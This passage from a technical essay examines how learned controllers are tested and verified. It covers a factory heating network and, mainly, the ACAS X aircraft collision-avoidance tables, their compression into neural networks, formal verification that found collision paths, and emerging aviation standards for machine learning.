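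A revised version then steered a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. It stayed within 50 km of the target more often than the conventional controller and used less power. Loon introduced it in normal operations only after this test. The flight hours amount to about three balloons aloft at a time, often in similar winds, so they do not count as 3,000 independent trials.

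### A factory heating network in simulation and in operation

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare direct comparison between a learned controller and the existing rule-based one, at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has a boiler, heat storage and two units that generate both heat and electricity. The learned controller chose new settings every three minutes. Its training algorithm, PPO, uses a fitted value function to improve the controller but not to select actions in operation.

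If the storage temperature left its permitted range, the rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range. Low-level controls for pumps and valves remained active throughout. The researchers had also restricted the learned controller to a few predefined settings and made each generating unit run for at least three hours once started.

| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Plant, rule-based | Plant, learned |
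|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of a generating unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Weighted total cost used in training | 1,839 | 1,345 | 95 | 297 |

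In simulation, the learned controller reduced operating costs by 18% and the weighted total by 27%. It ran the real plant stably, but its operating costs there were 4% higher than the rule-based controller's and its weighted total was three times as high, mainly because it let the water get too cold.

The researchers had calibrated the simulator with plant data, and over a two-day check its totals for electricity and gas were within 6% and 5% of the measurements. Those figures are for energy, but the largest deterioration was in temperature. Several calibrated parameters had also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that their values were compensating for something missing from the model.

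Some of the weakness had already appeared in simulation. The controller kept switching the storage between charging and discharging and never used the second generating unit, so it did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues blame missing forecasts, the weights in the training objective and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later costs. With three-minute steps, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only five hours, and a full day requires a factor of about 0.998.

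Three days of testing each is too little to show which controller is better in the long run. The researchers controlled the heat demand and the other loads, but the plant started each experiment in a different state, and the weighted total is sensitive to the starting state. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, although it also comes from a single short run.

Tests on other plants have had better results. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a cooling controller that, in simulation, matched an ideal planning controller on temperature but used 29% more energy. In a two-month test in the real building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The two comparisons used different baselines, so they do not show how much the controller's performance changed outside the simulator.

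### When test evidence expires

A trial tests one version of a controller, on a plant in a certain condition, in the situations that occurred. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply.

Retraining is the most abrupt change. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that when a standard deep Q-learning algorithm learns to play Atari games, a single network update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that an update also changes the network's output for states outside the training batch. Retraining on one kind of situation can therefore alter behaviour in another. Many of these changes may be harmless because the old and new actions have nearly the same value, but trials run before retraining cannot confirm that.

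An operator can check which old trials still count for a new version of the controller by feeding it the recorded states. If the new version is deterministic and chooses the same action at every step of a run, the run would have gone the same way. Few long runs would pass this check. If each action had an independent 10% chance of changing, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 would stay the same. A controller that keeps learning in operation never has test results for its current version.

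The plant can also change while the controller stays the same. Each percentage point of lost efficiency adds about €1.50 to the small battery's expected cost. At 97% efficiency the cost is €296.50, so the optimal controller meets a target of €300, but it misses that target once efficiency falls below about 94.6%. Lademann and colleagues mention gradual wear in industrial energy systems, along with added equipment and new electricity tariffs. Each of these changes may require an updated simulator and a retrained controller, which then needs new trials. Continued paired runs can give early warning, because a growing difference between the real and simulated bills indicates that the plant has changed.

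Finally, a test supports no conclusion about conditions it did not sample. Suppose 60 trials in summer produce no failures, but a tenth of all operation takes place in freezing weather. The trials put an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate in summer conditions, but the controller might fail every time in freezing weather. The bound on the overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 4.9% + 10%, or about 14%, and more summer trials cannot bring it below 10%.

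## A worked case: aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tracks nearby traffic and issues an advisory to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows a large set of hand-written rules. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up the expected cost of each possible advisory in a table computed by dynamic programming and issues the one with the lowest expected cost. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, as an example of the old system's limits. One crew followed TCAS while the other followed conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller, and the rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advisory to the first crew.

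ACAS Xa, the version for large passenger aircraft, gives vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for drones and can also advise turns. Researchers fitted neural networks to the table of turn advisories to save memory, then tried to prove the networks safe. Unlike most people who approximate a function, they already knew its value at every grid point.

### From a model of flight to a table of costs

The turn table has seven state variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five actions are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and left or right turns at 1.5° per second (weak) or 3° per second (strong).

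ACAS X assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It assigns a small penalty to issuing, reversing or strengthening an advisory. A probabilistic model describes how both aircraft may move and how quickly pilots respond.

The computation works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In a much simplified vertical example, height is divided into blocks, and ending in the same block as the intruder carries a penalty of 1,000. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.8 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.1 each. A climb advisory carries a penalty of 10 per step. It raises the aircraft by one block with probability 0.7 and by two with probability 0.2, and otherwise has no effect.

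| Height relative to the intruder | One step before: no advisory / climb | Two steps before: no advisory / climb |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 800 / 110 | 90 / 28 |
| One block above | 100 / 10 | 19 / 11 |
| Two blocks above | 0 / 10 | 1 / 10 |

One step before the possible collision, climbing from the intruder's level costs 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110. This is the lowest cost for that position, so the calculation for the previous step uses it as the future cost. When the aircraft is two blocks above the intruder, an advisory costs more than it saves by reducing the collision risk, so the best action is to issue no advisory.

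The real model had up to 10 million states in 2012, and a desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes. In flight, the sensors give only an uncertain position, so every second the system averages the costs over a weighted set of likely states and picks the advisory with the lowest average. To do this, it needs the cost of each advisory in each state, not just the best one.

The table also inherits the model's assumptions. In a simplified version, Kochenderfer and colleagues assumed that pilots always take five seconds to respond. The optimal logic then issued no new alerts in the last five seconds, because they would come too late. The actual model allows for a wide range of delays.

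### Tuning on simulated encounters

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Such events are too rare to count in radar recordings, so engineers fit a statistical model to recorded traffic and use it to simulate millions of close encounters. They also replay more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS issued an alert.

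A 2012 paper reported a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reported 0.0148 for ACAS X and 0.0360 for TCAS. TCAS's ratio differs by a factor of 2.5 between the two papers, presumably because the simulated conditions or the version of TCAS had changed. Comparisons within one study are more informative than the absolute figures.

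ACAS X itself caused more than half of the remaining risk. Of the 1.48%, 0.81 percentage points were near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without the system. The corresponding figure for TCAS was 1.62 points.

The 2013 results followed nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. All nine versions had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS, but the first reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS did. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

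The first three versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive ones, which require a climb or descent. The engineers added a penalty for the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one, and disruptive alerts fell to 28% below the TCAS level.

Changing the costs could not fix every problem. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories during approaches to parallel runways, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the extra advisories to the model, which did not represent such approaches, so ACAS X treated two aircraft flying side by side to neighbouring runways as a conflict. The engineers later computed a separate table for this procedure.

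An August 2013 flight test of ACAS Xa was meant to check that the logic behaved as it had in simulation, that the software could run on existing hardware and that crews found the alerts acceptable. The plan included twelve scenarios from normal operations, along with scripted conflicts. In terms of staged commissioning, this was limited operation with planned encounters. The test had too few encounters to measure a collision rate, because even in later simulations of ACAS Xu only about one encounter in 6,800 ended in a near mid-air collision.

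ACAS Xu flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) calls the test successful but gives no figures for it. ACAS Xa has since become an international standard, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019).

### Fitting a network to the table

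The full turn table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the costs vary smoothly leaves 120 million states with five costs each, or just over 2 GB. That was still too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues considered anything below 120 MB small enough, and they replaced the table with a neural network of about 600,000 parameters, which needs 2.4 MB.

Training the network with ordinary squared error gave accurate cost estimates but poor advice. In many states the action gap between the two best advisories is small, so a small error can reverse their order. Where the table advised a turn, the network chose the same turn only 72–74% of the time.

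Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises errors more heavily if they could change which advisory is chosen. Julian and Kochenderfer give a formula for a later version of this loss, where e is the predicted cost minus the true cost and N is the number of advisories.

- For the best advisory, the loss is 40(N−1)(e² + |e|) if its cost is overestimated, and e² otherwise.
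- For every other advisory, the loss is 40(e² + |e|) if its cost is underestimated, and e² otherwise.

Suppose the best of five advisories has a cost of 10 and the runner-up has a cost of 11. Predicting 10.8 for the best and 10.2 for the runner-up reverses their order, while predicting 9.2 and 11.8 preserves it. The total squared error is 1.28 in both cases, but the asymmetric loss is 288 for the first pair and 1.28 for the second.

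With the 2018 version of this loss, the network matched 90–94% of the table's turns. It chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of all states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had about 127 near mid-air collisions per million, compared with 155 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother interpolation. Between grid points, the table uses the nearest entry, while the network's output changes continuously.

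However, the network took 50 times as long to evaluate. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. They also changed the table to reduce split advisories, in which "clear of conflict" interrupts a series of turns. The table below shows the results of 10 million simulated encounters.

| System | Near mid-air collisions per million | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split advisory |
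|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated cost table | 147 | 67% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of small networks | 185 | 57% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump in the costs | 156 | 61% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After also training for later adjustments | 145 | 65% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first small networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass close to each other. The penalty applied only within a narrow band of states, and the networks could not reproduce the sharp jump at the band's edge. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back by formula after each network evaluation.

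The asymmetric loss caused the other problem. It widens the predicted gap between the best advisory and the rest. In the example, a true gap of 1 became 2.6. Designers fine-tune ACAS Xu with costs that the system adds to the table's values during operation. Adding a cost of 2 to the best advisory in the example would change the table's choice, because 12 is more than 11, but not the network's, because 11.2 is less than 11.8. Julian and colleagues solved this problem by including the added costs when they determined which advisory the loss should treat as best.

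The final networks were about as safe as the table in these simulations. If every encounter counts equally, the networks had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions and the table had about 1,472. Chance could easily explain that difference unless both systems failed in almost exactly the same encounters. The first version's increase of about 370 was much too large to be chance.

### Checking one advisory at a time

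Simulation tests a finite number of encounters, but a network's output can change between them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can prove a property for every input in a given range. Each unit in these networks outputs max(0, z), so it is linear on either side of zero. The program solves linear equations to search for an input that violates the property, and considers the two sides of a unit separately only when necessary. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violation exists.

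They tested ten properties on 45 prototype networks with 300 such units each. Six of the properties show the range of outcomes.

| Property | Input range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 1,500–1,800 feet away, both aircraft faster than about 960 feet per second | Held on all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 250–400 feet away, neither aircraft faster than 400 feet per second | Held on the one network tested |
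| Distant, much slower intruder: cost of "clear of conflict" below a set limit | More than 55,900 feet away, own speed at least 1,145 and intruder's at most 60 feet per second | Held on 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never the worst choice | Same as above | Held on 1 network, failed on 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | All distances, directions and speeds | No answer in the time allowed |
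| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Intruder behind and to the right, both aircraft at 600–1,200 feet per second | Failed on the one network tested |

A network can fail a property without being faulty. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 failures because the networks were designed to favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The last failure was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had already shown it, and the team planned to retrain the network.

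The successful proofs cover small regions. The first property in the table applies to about one part in 40 million of the networks' operating range, measured by volume. In that region, if the aircraft are at the same height, a near mid-air collision is certain whatever the advisory. At those speeds they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time.

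Each property concerns a single advisory at a single moment, so checking larger regions would still not establish whether the aircraft collide. That depends on how they move, on later advisories and on whether pilots comply. A collision rate also depends on how often each situation occurs in real traffic. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". Successors such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the convolutional networks common in image processing, cover more kinds of network but do not model the aircraft's motion.

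### Following an encounter to its end

Julian and Kochenderfer added that motion. Their method divides the states into small cells, bounds the advisories the network could issue in each cell, and computes every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. If no chain of cells leads to a near mid-air collision, the system is safe within the assumed limits on acceleration and turning. They used the method to prove safety for two simplified open-source systems modelled on ACAS Xa and Xu. For the system that advises turns, they fixed the aircraft speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. When they relaxed the limits on how the aircraft could move, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

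Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined prototype networks for the whole range of speeds. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The analysis works backwards:

1. Round each state to a grid before passing it to the network, so that there are only finitely many inputs to check.
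2. Divide all the collision states into about 1.3 million pieces.
3. For each piece, compute the states one second earlier from which an advisory would lead there, and keep only those in which the network would issue that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the chain reaches a state beyond the system's range of about 60,800 feet, where encounters begin.

A chain that reaches the starting range is a complete path to a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed such paths with the original networks and without rounding, and usually found a collision in less than a minute.

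In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and its direction, one of the network's inputs, jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

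Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded system, and only for restricted speeds. One proof covered every intruder speed but required the system's own aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another covered only the fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. Using the original networks, Bak and Tran found a collision when the system's own aircraft flew at 964 feet per second. They did not test whether the cost table would have avoided the collisions they found, so the fault may lie in the table, the compression or the system's limited range.

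They also ran random simulations under the same assumptions. With both aircraft starting at the same height, each batch of 1.5 million encounters averaged about 17 collisions, almost all with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million encounters, no aircraft faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different heights, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision.

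The search shows that a collision is possible but not how often it would happen. The random simulations do not give the collision rate in real flight either, because they drew all speeds and directions with equal probability.

### Which evidence caught which fault

Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, simulated encounters between drones that followed ACAS Xu's guidance for keeping a safe distance. The drones could get stuck repeatedly turning away from each other and back towards their routes, and never reach their destinations. This fault shows up only when the simulation includes a destination. ACAS Xu receives positions and speeds but no planned routes, so a better fit to its table would not fix the problem.

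The next table compares this fault with earlier ones.

| Fault | Evidence that revealed it | Measure that did not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reversals in 21 seconds | Replayed encounters, examined one by one | Risk ratio, already better than that of TCAS |
| Too many alerts on parallel approaches | Simulation of that procedure | Overall alert rate, 40% below that of TCAS |
| Wrong turns after a squared-error fit | Comparison with the table's advisories | Average error in the predicted costs |
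| Networks that ignored later adjustments | Simulation of the complete system | Comparison with the unadjusted table |
| A turn into the intruder's path | Backward search from collision states | Proofs about single advisories |
| Drones that never reach their destinations | Simulation with planned routes | Collision rates, since the drones need not collide |

### Standards for learned components

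According to Stroeve and Kroon, the published standard for ACAS Xu (DO-386 in the United States, ED-275 in Europe) specifies lookup tables totaling 5 GB instead of the neural networks. These tables are more than twice the size of the table the networks were meant to replace.

Aviation standards for neural networks are still being developed. The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee first reviewed existing standards to establish why they could not be relied on for AI, and SAE International published the review in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee then drafted ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025. At that time the committee aimed to publish the standard in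 June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. EASA (2026) expects evidence that a system performs its function safely within a declared range of conditions. That evidence includes representative data, robustness tests, a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitoring after deployment.

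For a network fitted to a cost table, the data requirement is unusually easy to meet because the training set can include every grid point. Showing that the table's costs and traffic model are right would be harder. For ACAS Xa, that took nine rounds of simulation.

EASA distinguishes between AI that assists a human and AI that acts automatically under human oversight. A network that advises a pilot would probably belong to the first group, and one that turns a drone by itself would probably belong to the second.

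The November 2025 proposal covers both groups, but only for supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A network trained to reproduce a finished table would count as supervised learning, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning would not be covered until a later extension. EUROCAE's 2025 work programme set a target of June 2027 for a report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.
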